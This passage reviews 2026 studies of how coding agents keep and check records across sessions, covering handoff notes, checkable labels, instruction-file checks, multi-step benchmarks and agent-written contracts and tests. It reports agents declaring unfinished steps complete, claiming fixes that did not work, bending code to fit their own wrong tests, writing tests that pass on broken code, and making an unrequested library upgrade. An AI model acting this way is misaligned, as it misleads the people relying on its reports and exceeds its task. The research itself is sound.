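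The experiment provides little evidence that anchors improve the finished work. Of the hidden tests that initially failed and that the agent could have repaired, Haiku fixed a median of 10% with anchored claims and none with the other records. Sonnet fixed 85% with anchored claims, 77% with notes and 80% with no record. Hsu and colleagues calculated these figures after the fact and make no claim about repairs. They also found that no session, with or without anchors, invented content to replace what the new version withheld, so the experiment can't show that the "unprovable" label discourages such guesses, as it is meant to.

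### Checking the record and delivering it as prose

An anchor detects a change but doesn't establish whether the claim is still true. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) combines anchors with tests. A developer attaches a structured label to an important function, describing its purpose, its contract and its connections to other parts of the system. The label also includes the command for a test. For example, the label for a function that gives VIP customers 10% off orders above 100 contains this rule in words and the name of the test that checks the discount.

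The tool stores four fingerprints when it runs the tests: of the function's code, the description, the contract and the test commands. A label is *fresh* if all four still match. It is *supported* if it has at least one test command and every such command passes. It is valid only if both conditions hold:

Valid = Fresh and Supported.

The two conditions catch different problems. If a change in another file breaks the VIP discount, the test fails even though the fingerprints still match. If somebody changes the description from 10% to 20%, its fingerprint no longer matches, although the test still passes. As with any anchor, a description that was wrong from the start would still count as valid, because the test checks only the function.

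Gao tested the tool on 17 functions from three small Python libraries, making 50 changes to their code, descriptions or test commands and 17 unrelated edits elsewhere in the same files. The tool reported all 50 changes and raised no false alarms. A rules file generated from the same labels, similar to an AGENTS.md, detected none of the changes because a plain text file has no way to check for them. The test for false alarms was limited because none of the unrelated edits reformatted a labelled function, which would have changed its fingerprint. This part of the study used artificial edits to measure whether the tool can detect outdated records, not how often records become outdated in practice.

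Gao also examined whether the information reaches the agent. A language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had to plan 26 requested changes, including which tests to run. For 11 of these changes, the labels contained a relevant test command.

| What the model received | Exact test command named |
|---|---|
| Rules file generated from the labels | 11 of 11 |
| The labels themselves | 9 of 11 |
| Parts of the source code found by text search | 5 of 11 |
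| The labels without their test commands | 1 of 11 |

In the two cases where the labels did not lead to the exact command, the model chose a broader command that included the right test. The difference in results came from the information itself, and a prose file delivered it at least as well as the structured label. Gao concludes that a project should keep the checked label as its source and generate the rules file from it. This arrangement could have prevented the stale test command in pyflow's AGENTS.md. When the tests moved to another folder, the command in the label would have failed, which would have invalidated the label until someone corrected it.

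The model in the study wrote plans but no code, so the results don't show whether labels lead to better software. Developers would also have to write and approve the labels, which is why Gao recommends them only for the most important functions.

### Structure without checking

EA-Graph's claims and Gao's labels are both checkable and more structured than ordinary notes, so part of their advantage might come from the structure. KC and Budathoki (2026) tested structure alone in *Handoff Debt*. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public Python projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. An agent began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points, such as after its first edit or its first test result. This produced 181 half-finished states of the code.

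A new agent then took over from each state with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work: the files alone, the complete log of the first agent's actions, a freely written summary, or a structured note. The structured note had fixed fields. A program filled in some from the log, such as the changed files and the last test command, and a language model filled in others, such as the remaining doubts and the recommended next step. The 181 states, four kinds of information and three successor models gave 2,172 runs. The table shows the share of runs that solved the task and, in brackets, the median number of events, which are the agent's actions and the results it received.

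| Successor | Files alone | Complete log | Free summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% (99) | 52.5% (41) | 51.4% (53) | 50.8% (55) |
| Gemma | 42.5% (49) | 49.2% (21) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (39) |
| Devstral | 34.3% (175) | 49.2% (73) | 43.6% (123) | 44.8% (125) |

With either kind of note, the successor needed 20% to 46% fewer events and processed 42% to 63% less text. These figures exclude the effort of writing the notes. The notes had a smaller effect on success, and only Devstral's gains were too large to attribute to chance.

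Structured notes did no better overall than free summaries. Success rates with the two formats differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and all three successors needed slightly more events with structured notes. The better format varied by task. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, the structured note left it unclear whether the earlier agent's change had passed its tests, and the successor failed where one with a free summary succeeded. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the structured note recorded the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the unfinished repair, and only the successor with that note solved the task.

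Prose notes also helped successors preserve finished work. In 61 of the 181 states, the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers interrupted it, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral ended with a working solution in 77% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 98% when it also had a free summary. A test for the repaired behavior might have worked as well, but the researchers did not try that.

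No program checked either kind of note, so the study can compare structured notes with free text but can't compare notes with checks. Conditions were also ideal for notes, because each successor began with exactly the files that the note described, and the note had no time to go stale. The instructions told every successor to treat the earlier agent's information as historical evidence and to verify important claims. The results therefore measure improvements in the work and reductions in effort over a single handover. They don't show what happens to the same note after 20 more sessions.

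The value of such a history also depends on which model wrote it. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model in the middle of SWE-bench tasks. They either passed on the full history of the work or deleted it and kept only the edited files. When the stronger model took over, deleting the history raised the success rate from 69.2% to 72.4% for a pair of Claude models and from 67.5% to 79.7% for a pair of GPT models. When the weaker model took over, deleting the history lowered the success rate from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair. A newer, stronger model that inherits an old project may therefore do better without some of its predecessor's reasoning. The same test of the restaurant bill would give the same result whichever model wrote it, although a weaker model might write a weaker test.

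### Turning an instruction file into checks

Many instruction files contain rules that a program could enforce. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a tool that generates the necessary checks. A language model reads each rule together with the headings above it and restates it so that it makes sense on its own. Other steps then turn the rule into a small program, depending on what it governs:

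- **Commands:** The instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids the command `npm run compile`. The generated program intercepts the command, blocks it and shows the agent the rule.
- **Code style:** The program searches the source code for a forbidden pattern, such as an outdated way of writing a function.
- **Architecture:** The program maps which parts of the project import which others and reports forbidden connections.

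Some rules need judgment, such as a ban on using another component's stored data without a proper interface. For these, the tool uses a language model's assessment and only issues a warning.

Sharma tested the tool on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, using an agent based on GPT-5.2. All the runs included an AGENTS.md file. In some, the agent got no further help. In others, it received up to five rounds of feedback, either from the generated checks or from a second language model that compared its changes with the file.

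| | File only | Feedback from a model | Feedback from checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Median time per task | 185 s | 379 s | 240 s |

The violation figures indicate whether the agent acts on the record, but they are partly circular because the checks that gave the agent feedback also produced the score. The second model's review of the final changes is a more independent measure, and it shows almost no difference. The model found no fault with 30.1% of the changes made with the checks and 29.2% of those made with the file only. The review may have focused on other kinds of problem, but it doesn't confirm the improvement.

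The checks also raised false alarms. When Sharma ran them on the existing code of the 12 projects, they reported 5,435 violations. Human reviewers examined a random sample of 384 and judged 82.8% to be genuine and the other 66 to be false alarms. If the sample is representative, about 930 of the 5,435 reports were false. The tool is strict by design. For example, it would turn the rule "Use pnpm" into a ban on three competing package managers everywhere, even if the rule's author had only one folder in mind. Sharma argues that false alarms show developers which rules are too vague. But a stateless agent usually can't ask the author what a rule meant, so it may change correct code to satisfy a faulty check. Some of the 88.3% probably reflects such changes.

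The number of solved tasks is stronger evidence that the work improved, because the benchmark's own tests determined it. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it failed with only the file, and failed nine that it had solved. Such a difference would arise by chance about 3% of the time, without a correction for the several comparisons in the study. The agent with only the file had no additional rounds, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the agent with feedback from a model had as many rounds as the one with the checks and solved no more tasks than the one with only the file. In pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the number of solved tasks fell from three of six to none. This could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with too many checks getting in the way.

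The projects' code predated AGENTS.md files, so Sharma had a language model write them from existing documentation and configuration. Because all the files were new, the experiment did not test what happens when a rule becomes outdated. In Xu and Wu's projects, where the instruction file contradicted the code, the tool would have generated checks that enforced the outdated conventions, even on an agent that had correctly followed the code. Sharma expects such a conflict to prompt developers to correct the file. That is plausible if a person sees the error, but an unattended agent may just follow the outdated rule.

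### Memory outside code repositories

Agents that act as personal assistants also have to remember facts from earlier sessions. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) stores these facts as typed Python values and adds functions that check them. In one example, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy in March 2024 and, ten months later, a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. Both records have a field for the class of drug, so a function of about a dozen lines can detect the match and raise an alert before the user asks anything. An assistant that searches its notes for "sinus infection", the reason for the prescription, might never find the allergy.

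Li tested several uses of this memory, with different results:

- **Recalling facts.** In a test with 300 questions about long conversations, removing the typed values lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance.
- **Counting and averaging.** For questions such as how many international trips the user took in a year, the typed memory gave the right answer 99% of the time. Two systems that search for relevant notes managed 43% and 6%. But a model that received all the records as ordinary data, together with a Python interpreter, scored 100%. It evidently needed complete data and a way to calculate, but not types.
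- **Raising alerts.** In 40 scenarios with a hidden problem, such as the allergy, the system with automatic checks detected all 40. Mem0, which stores facts as text, detected 36. The typed memory *without* the automatic checks detected only 21.

The last comparison is the most relevant to checkable annotations. An unchecked typed record did worse than plain text, and running the checks in advance made up the difference. On 20 harder scenarios, however, the full system detected 17 problems and Mem0 detected 16, so the full system's lead over plain text is uncertain. The score also counts only detected problems, so a program that raised every possible alarm would get full marks. The test therefore does not measure whether users would tolerate the alerts.

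The study also contains an accidental example of correct code next to false prose. One check raises an alert if a passport expires less than 180 days after the start of a trip. A trip to Tokyo begins on January 15, 2025, and the passport expires on February 18, 34 days later. The check correctly raises an alert, but its message gives the expiry as "34 days before Tokyo". The program calculates the number, but nothing checks the word "before".

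Another of Li's experiments supports keeping a prose record as well. When a language model rewrote the typed memory after every session, it kept dropping earlier facts, and accuracy on the 300 questions was 65.7%. A plain list of facts, with none deleted or overwritten, reached 75.7%. The final design keeps that list and periodically regenerates the typed memory from all of it, which raised accuracy to 78.0%. Gao's arrangement does the reverse and generates the prose from the checked label. The list is the more complete source for conversations because they begin as prose, whereas a fact about a function can be tested against the function itself.

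*Metis* (2026) compares two ways for an agent to store what it learned from the same past runs: as written advice or as small programs it can call as tools. The tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. The programs made later runs more efficient because one call replaced several steps, but creating them took about 2.5 times as many turns as creating the written advice.

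The programs also transferred less well to new tasks. The researchers compared memory built from all the tasks, including the one being tested, with memory built only from earlier tasks. Performance with the earlier-only memory was 5.6 percentage points lower for written advice and 22.3 points lower for programs. Part of each drop occurs because the first tasks in a sequence have little memory to draw on. But an agent can also adapt or ignore written advice that doesn't suit a new task, while a program does the same thing whether or not it is right for the task.

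These programs carry out work instead of checking it, so the result doesn't show that checks transfer poorly. But it resembles the problem with the bill-splitting test that enforces an order nobody promised. The system in *Metis* limits this risk by storing new experience as text and turning a plan into a program only after the agent has reused it often enough. It keeps facts and warnings as prose.

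## Benchmarks in which agents build on their own earlier code

*Handoff Debt* followed each task through a single handover. In a multi-step benchmark, an agent returns to the same project for up to 15 rounds, so a mistake in the first round can still cause problems in the last.

Harbor's *Multi-step Tasks*, the documentation of a tool for running such benchmarks, describes the usual arrangement. All steps share one set of files, and each step starts with the files as the agent left them. Each step has its own instruction and tests, and a grading program runs the tests when the agent stops. In the restaurant bill example, the first step might ask the agent to write `split_bill`, the second to add tips, and the third to add refunds. The third step's tests would cover refunds and usually also check that ordinary bills still add up.

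Such a benchmark tests statelessness only if each step starts with an empty context. Otherwise the agent can reread the conversation in which it made its earlier decisions.

### Which benchmarks clear the context

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 steps, each run in a fresh container (an isolated environment). At each step, the agent receives the new specification and its earlier files, but not the earlier conversation.

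*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one session running through all the rounds of a task. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) also uses long sessions, in which the user reveals a design over about 60 requests.

It is less certain whether the conversation carries over between steps in the largest benchmark, from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026). Neither the paper nor Harbor's documentation specifies this. In most tasks, the agent is instructed to maintain a handoff note in the project, which would be of little use if it still had the conversation. Shen and colleagues also had to extend Harbor to keep a session alive between rounds. These details suggest, but don't prove, that the context is cleared.

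Each task in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has only one step. The agent receives the release notes for the next version of a Python project and must implement the whole release, starting from code that people wrote.

| Benchmark | Size | Context between steps | Are earlier requirements tested again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | 36 problems, 196 steps | Cleared | Yes |
| Multi-step SWE | 69 tasks, 574 steps | Probably cleared | In most tasks |
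| EvoCode-Bench | 26 tasks, 227 rounds | Kept | Yes, if still valid |
| When the Specification Emerges | 20 tasks, about 60 requests each | Kept | Only the final program is graded |
| SWE-EVO | 48 tasks, one step each | No later step | Existing tests must still pass |

The SWE-EVO scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5 solved at most 20.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 22.9%, and GPT-5.4 solved 25%. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single repair. GLM-4.7 had the highest SWE-EVO score, 39.6%, when run in a program called SWE-agent. It solved only 4.2% when run in OpenHands, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

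### Results on Multi-step SWE

Each task in Multi-step SWE follows the history of real software. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua language, then upgrades it in four steps to version 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes some numerical results, so the agent has to break some earlier behaviour on purpose and preserve the rest. Other tasks add features, move an old application to newer technology, or make a library faster without changing its output. A task has 5 to 15 steps, with a median of eight, and the agent gets two to four hours for each.

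Zeng and colleagues ran each of nine models four times on every task and counted a run as successful only if it passed every step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but succeeded in only 18.5% of its runs. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model.

The agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent declared the work complete in its final message and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Overall, 65% of steps failed. Among the steps that an agent declared complete without reservation, 57% failed, so more than half the entries in a progress log copied from those declarations would have been false. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 26%.

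Agents typically stopped working when the visible tests or their own tests passed. In a task about web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but got the size of some elements wrong. The visible tests included two cases of this kind of sizing, and the hidden tests included 22. In successful runs, agents more often compared the program with an independent standard. In a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an established test program and fixed the bugs it exposed.

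Checks in the project did not always help. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two values in an email command to match an incorrect test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace required the original order. In another run, a type checker flagged 11 functions, and Claude Fable 5.1 judged the errors acceptable and moved on.

### How often agents broke earlier behaviour

The error analysis includes an example of an agent breaking something that had worked, but not a count of the steps that failed for this reason. While updating an old Java application, GPT-6 Astra also upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reverted the change.

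In the 18 optimisation tasks, the agent has to make functions faster without changing their output. The grader records correctness separately from speed, and it also tests the functions that the agent optimised in earlier steps. The output was correct in 94.3% of 4,068 results. For this kind of work, that puts a rough upper limit of 5.7% on the share of results with an error in a new or old function. Most failures occurred because the code was not fast enough.

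In these tasks the agents also received instructions for checking the functions. They could therefore check whether they were keeping their promise, and they seldom broke it. This is encouraging for checkable annotations, but the promise was also unusually simple, because an optimisation task changes none of the required behaviour, whereas a Lua upgrade changes some of it.

SlopCodeBench allows a more direct estimate for sessions that start without memory. Its strictest score requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier steps, while another score ignores the earlier tests. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all the new tests in 28.1% of steps (55 of 196) but passed every test in only 14.8% (29). So in 26 of those 55 steps (47%), the program failed at least one earlier test. The same calculation gives 30% to 63% across the 15 models.

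These figures overstate how often agents break working code, because an earlier test may never have passed. They show how often a session meets its new specification in full while the program still fails to meet an earlier one. The agent in such a session receives neither the earlier specifications nor their tests.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each step, and the steps are independent. The chance that it passes all of a task's eight steps is then

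0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43,

or 43%. To have an even chance of finishing, the agent would need to pass each step about 92% of the time.

Under this model, with a 56.8% chance per step, Claude Opus 5.5 would complete about 1% of eight-step tasks, and only about 6% (0.568⁵) even if every task had just five steps. It completed 18.5% of its runs, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the runs.

One likely reason is that errors carry forward. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. A broken Lua 5.3 interpreter is a poor basis for a Lua 5.4 interpreter, and the grader may keep failing the program for the same mistake.

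But differences in difficulty would produce a similar pattern even if no error ever carried forward. Suppose an agent always passes the steps of half the tasks and has an 80% chance of passing each step of the other half. Its average is still 90%, but the chance of completing an eight-step task is

(1 + 0.8⁸) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

In this example, a failed step is also a sign that the task is hard, so the next step is more likely to fail too. The 70.2% and 14.1% also combine nine models of very different ability. Zeng and colleagues suggest separating these effects by starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones, but leave this for future work.

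An agent can fail one step of a task and still pass a later one. One task is to write a program that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum under 14 versions of its rules. Three of the 36 runs passed the thirteenth step and six passed the fourteenth, so at least three recovered after failing the thirteenth.

### Losses within a continuous session

EvoCode-Bench includes the comparison that Multi-step SWE lacks. In the main test, the agent builds on its own code, and the run ends at the first failed round. A round earns credit if any of four attempts reaches and passes it. In a second test, the agent starts from a correct reference solution in place of all the earlier work and has one attempt at a single round.

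Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.0 when it built on its own code and 76.7 when it started from the reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.0 and 78.9. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a run that fails in round 3 gets no credit for later rounds it never attempted. Shen and colleagues therefore also looked at individual rounds. When agents failed a round working from their own code, they could pass it from the reference solution 57.0% of the time. In round 1, where both tests start from the same files, the figure was 15.0%, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difference is luck. The figures for later rounds may still be too high if they include rounds that a run never reached.

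Each task ran in a single session, so the end of a session cannot explain these losses. The agents had received the earlier requirements in the same conversation and still produced code that made later rounds harder. Some apparent forgetting between sessions may therefore have other causes, such as poor early design, which better records would not fix.

A language model classified the failures, and the researchers reviewed its labels. The most common cause by far was a missed requirement. This category includes both new requirements and older ones that still applied, so it doesn't show how many earlier commitments agents forgot. Among the strongest agents, 18.2% of failures in advanced rounds were regressions, in which a new edit broke something that had worked. Weaker agents also left old behaviour in place after a new instruction had replaced it.

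One task shows why this is difficult. Over 15 rounds, the agent builds a program that processes data files and records a fingerprint of each result. Round 5 changes the type of fingerprint, and round 10 renames the field that stores it. The benchmark's creators had updated the tests in advance to match each change. In an ordinary project, the agent would have to decide which old tests to rewrite and which still described behavior the program had to keep. In the benchmark's early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that only added features and 25.0% of those that overturned an earlier requirement.

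### Declining code quality

Most of these scores depend on what the program does. Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changes as sessions add to it. One measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For each function, let *C* be its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through the code and rises with each condition or loop. Let *L* be its number of lines. The function's weight is

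*C* × √*L*.

Erosion is the total weight of functions with a *C* above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. If a program has one function of 16 lines with a complexity of 5, and another of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, their weights are 20 and 200. The erosion is 200/220, or about 0.91.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. In one project by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps because the agent kept adding nearly identical blocks of code instead of writing a shared function.

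Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 public Python repositories. The repositories also deteriorated more slowly, but a benchmark step and the interval between two sampled commits can represent very different amounts of work. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem. The decline in code quality matters for the claim that agents can work out facts again from the code, since tangled code takes more effort to understand. However, the study did not test whether erosion causes agents to break more promises.

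Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts, one listing bad habits to avoid and one requiring a plan. Both produced cleaner code from the start, but in most cases it still deteriorated from step to step. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps in which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. General advice in prose therefore improved the code's style but did not help the agent meet its commitments.

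### When requirements arrive gradually

Yan and colleagues tested whether an agent stays faithful to a design it learns piece by piece. They took 20 recent machine learning papers and divided their methods into 371 components. In some sessions, the agent received the whole paper at the start, while in others it received the design through a long series of requests. A language model then scored each component of the finished program against the paper from 0 to 4.

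Claude Code averaged 3.03 with the whole paper and 2.72 with gradual requests. Codex averaged about 3.24 either way. But both agents reused much less of their own earlier work with gradual requests. The final programs used 15% of the functions and other elements that earlier modules provided for reuse, compared with about 30% with the whole paper.

In one project, a program for modelling large molecules, the user had specified by request 40 of 97 that each update should change three sets of values. The agent wrote a module that did this. When it later combined all the parts, it bypassed the module and left one of the three sets, the molecules' coordinates, out of the update.

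A check can also miss this kind of failure. Suppose a later session writes a new checkout page that divides the bill with its own code instead of calling `split_bill`. Customers can still lose a cent even though the test of `split_bill` passes. To prevent this, the project also needs a test of the final bill.

Yan and colleagues also built ProjectGuard, which keeps a record of the project outside the conversation. The record lists design decisions and summarises the files and functions in the current code. Before each request, ProjectGuard gives the agent the relevant parts of the record. It can also start a fresh session when the context is nearly full. With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's average rose from 2.72 to 3.00, which closed 90% of the gap, and the number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181.

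This is good evidence that a well-delivered record can preserve decisions through a long project. The record was essentially a set of notes. Besides storing information, the tool selected what was relevant to each request and warned about compatibility. The experiment does not show which of these functions produced the improvement.

### Why these results cannot rank notes against checks

The five benchmarks compared models, prompts, starting points, and work with and without ProjectGuard. None gave some agents notes and others checks containing the same information. Their results show that agents often fail to preserve earlier requirements, but not which form of record would prevent this.

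EvoCode-Bench comes closest to varying how requirements are recorded. Four of its tasks put the lasting requirements in project files such as a specification or AGENTS.md. Agents averaged 50.1 on these tasks and about 21 on the tasks that gave the requirements in messages. Requirements might last better in a file than in a conversation, but both forms are prose rather than machine-checkable annotations. The tasks also differed in content, and four are too few to separate the effect of the files from the effect of the content.

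The graders' tests are not evidence for checkable annotations either. Most of them are hidden, so an agent can't run them and fix any failures before finishing.

SlopCodeBench could be adapted to make the missing comparison, since it already clears the context and has tests for every earlier requirement. Some sessions would receive a selection of the old tests, others a prose list of the requirements those tests cover, and the rest only the code. The grader would have to use different tests of the same requirements, so that an agent could not succeed only by fitting its code to the examples it had seen.

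## The quality of the contracts and tests that agents write

Outside benchmarks, agents often write the contracts and tests themselves, and later sessions can edit them. A contract or test therefore helps the next session only if its author got the requirement right and nobody has weakened it since.

### Sound and complete contracts

Take a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number there. This contract is sound, because it never rejects a correct program. It is also complete, because it rejects every wrong one. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use this function to show how a small slip can cost a contract either property:

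| Postcondition | −2 for the list −5, −2, −10 (right) | 20 for the list 5, 2, 10 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| In the list, and at least as large as every number | Accepts | Rejects |
| The same, and not negative | Rejects | Rejects |
| At least as large as every number | Accepts | Accepts |

Banning negative results makes the contract unsound. Leaving out the requirement that the result be in the list makes it incomplete.

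Prasetya and colleagues treat incompleteness, where a contract misses errors, as more dangerous than false alarms, because a developer who sees a false alarm can repair the contract once, while a missed error stays hidden. The two faults are closer in severity for stateless agents, because an agent may respond to a false alarm by changing correct code.

A missing precondition also makes a contract unsound. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number. Its author meant it only for whole numbers above 1 that are not prime. A language model wrote a postcondition without these limits, and a verifier then tried 1 and reported a bug in a correct function.

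### How often models write correct contracts

Richter and Wehrheim asked three models to write contracts for 164 small Python functions from their names and descriptions, without the code. A verifier then searched for up to a minute for an input on which a correct version of the function would violate the contract. It found no such input for 81.1% of the contracts written by GPT-5 (Chat). When the same model wrote only postconditions, the figure was 13.0%, mostly because nothing ruled out invalid inputs. This problem didn't show up in ordinary testing, where the correct functions satisfied 86.6% of those postconditions on the benchmark's test inputs.

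Far fewer contracts were complete. Richter and Wehrheim ran the contracts against wrong versions of each function, with a median of 55 per function, and a complete contract had to expose all of them. GPT-5 scored 29.9% on completeness. The paper gives this figure in one place as a share of the sound contracts and in another as a share of all contracts, so either 24% or 30% of the contracts were both sound and complete. The incomplete ones still had some value, because the verifier could detect 73% of the wrong versions with a sound contract.

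Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 harder tasks that required complete preconditions and postconditions. The best model, Claude 3.7, was right 78% of the time on average, and no model solved every task. Most models failed when the postcondition needed a loop or recursion. These models are all much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

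Models may keep making the same kinds of mistake after these scores are out of date. The one task that every model failed involved a function that returns the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits, such as "11", as runs of letters. Prasetya and colleagues acknowledge that a human programmer might make the same mistake. They also found that, although the handwritten tests exercised every branch of the programs, 32 of Claude 3.7's postconditions (9.6% of those that had seemed correct) passed all of these tests but failed on automatically generated ones.

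### Proofs that leave out part of the requirement

A verifier can't catch these mistakes, because it takes the specification as given. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, demonstrated this with K, a framework for defining the rules of a programming language and proving claims about programs written in it. They prepared 12 pairs of packages, each package with a program, a specification and a proof. In one package of each pair, they planted a defect in the modelled behaviour or in the proof's assumptions, yet all 24 proofs passed. In one defective package, an added rule skipped a function's faulty body and supplied the result the specification required.

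GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the packages. It found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean packages. With only 12 defects, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 76%.

Agents also make such mistakes without anyone planting them. One specification for a function that splits text into words covered only four of the 29 characters that Python treats as white space. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna had to prove what a summing loop does, and two of its three attempts proved the claim only for inputs of zero or less. The equivalent for `split_bill` would be a proof that covers only a bill of $0.00. Callers with larger bills would get no guarantee, which is why the substitution rule forbids stronger preconditions. The researchers caught both incomplete proofs by checking them against a separate list of inputs that every claim had to cover.

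Zhai and colleagues also tested whether written advice improves specifications by giving some agents procedures that experts had drawn from earlier failures. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the number of acceptable claims rose from 15 to 19 out of 31, and with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it fell from 17 to 16. Both differences could be due to chance.

### Tests that pass on broken code

Most projects rely on tests, which can be incomplete in the same way. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues gave agents 90 tasks, each to write tests for an existing project. The grader ran each agent's tests twice, once on the working code and once after removing the body of the function under test. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

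One task concerned a function in paperless-ngx, a document management program, that processes incoming email. The function can mark messages as read, delete them or move them to another folder. The emptied version returned zero. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which the messages had already been read, so even the working function had nothing to do. The test required a result of zero, no changes and two messages still in the mailbox, and the emptied function met all three conditions. The reference solution used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read.

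Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern in the failures of the best models. The agents wrote many tests with weak assertions, which checked what a function should do but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. Those omissions matter a great deal to later sessions, because many promises are about what must not change.

GPT-5.4 produced acceptable tests in 44% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 39%, each running in its own company's coding agent. An attempt could fail just for leaving out a case that the experts had listed, so these scores do not measure how often tests pass on broken code. Stronger models generally wrote fewer, better-targeted tests, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their strength.

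Emptying a function is also a crude way to break it. A test that checks only that `split_bill` returns three shares would fail on an empty function but still accept three shares of 333 cents.

### What a passing check establishes

People write incomplete tests too, and an agent may read too much into a pass. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. Programs often hold output back briefly, and a flush sends it immediately, but in this case the flush command had no effect. Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small model, did not fix the command and instead made the program flush after every write.

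The project's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and checked whether a flush had happened at any point. It passed because writing the text had caused a flush. The agent reported the problem as fixed, but the command still did nothing, and the edit had broken outputs that can't be flushed. Another model, Devstral, repaired the command properly and also passed the test. An agent in a later session that saw only the test result could not have told the two edits apart.

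Devstral made a different mistake on another Django problem, where it claimed a fix although neither requested test suite had run. Its edit used an undefined name in a function that the test runner needed, so the runner crashed before it reached the tests. Gao restored the original function for the start-up phase only, and the tests then ran and failed.

Gao also gave two models records of 16 checks and asked what the records established. All 122 answers gave the right verdict, but 16 misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed, so 22% would have misled the next session if left as notes. The experiment was small and artificial, and Gao does not estimate how often such errors occur in real projects. Still, the results suggest that a session should leave the check and the command that runs it, not only a sentence about the outcome.

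### Whether a contract helps the agent that reads it

A model can also benefit from reading a contract that is never checked. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,007 programming competition problems. A model wrote a contract from each problem's description, then wrote the program from both the description and the contract. The contracts were never run as checks. The researchers also trained a version of each model to write contracts, and had it review and repair its own work.

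The results for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the five models, show how much each part of the repaired contracts contributed:

| Given in addition to the description | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 198 | 19.66% |
| Invariants only | 204 | 20.26% |
| Preconditions only | 208 | 20.66% |
| Postconditions only | 211 | 20.95% |
| The complete contract | 213 | 21.15% |

The complete contract added 15 problems out of 1,007. Postconditions alone added 13, so the other parts contributed little beyond that. Gidey and colleagues call the differences between kinds of contract small and do not claim that the ranking would hold elsewhere. Contracts from the untrained model, which are closer to what an ordinary agent would write, added only one problem.

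All five models did better with contracts, by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points after training and repair. The experiment may understate the value of a contract to a later session, because the model always had the full description, which the contract could only restate. A new session in an old project often has no such description, and the contract may be the only record of the requirement.

The quality of the contracts limited the benefit. Two of the researchers compared Qwen3.5-27B's final contracts with the problem descriptions and judged 426 of the 1,007 (42%) correct. The model solved 31% of the problems with a correct contract and 14% of those with a defective one. Contract quality did not necessarily cause this gap, since both contracts and programs are easier to write for easier problems.

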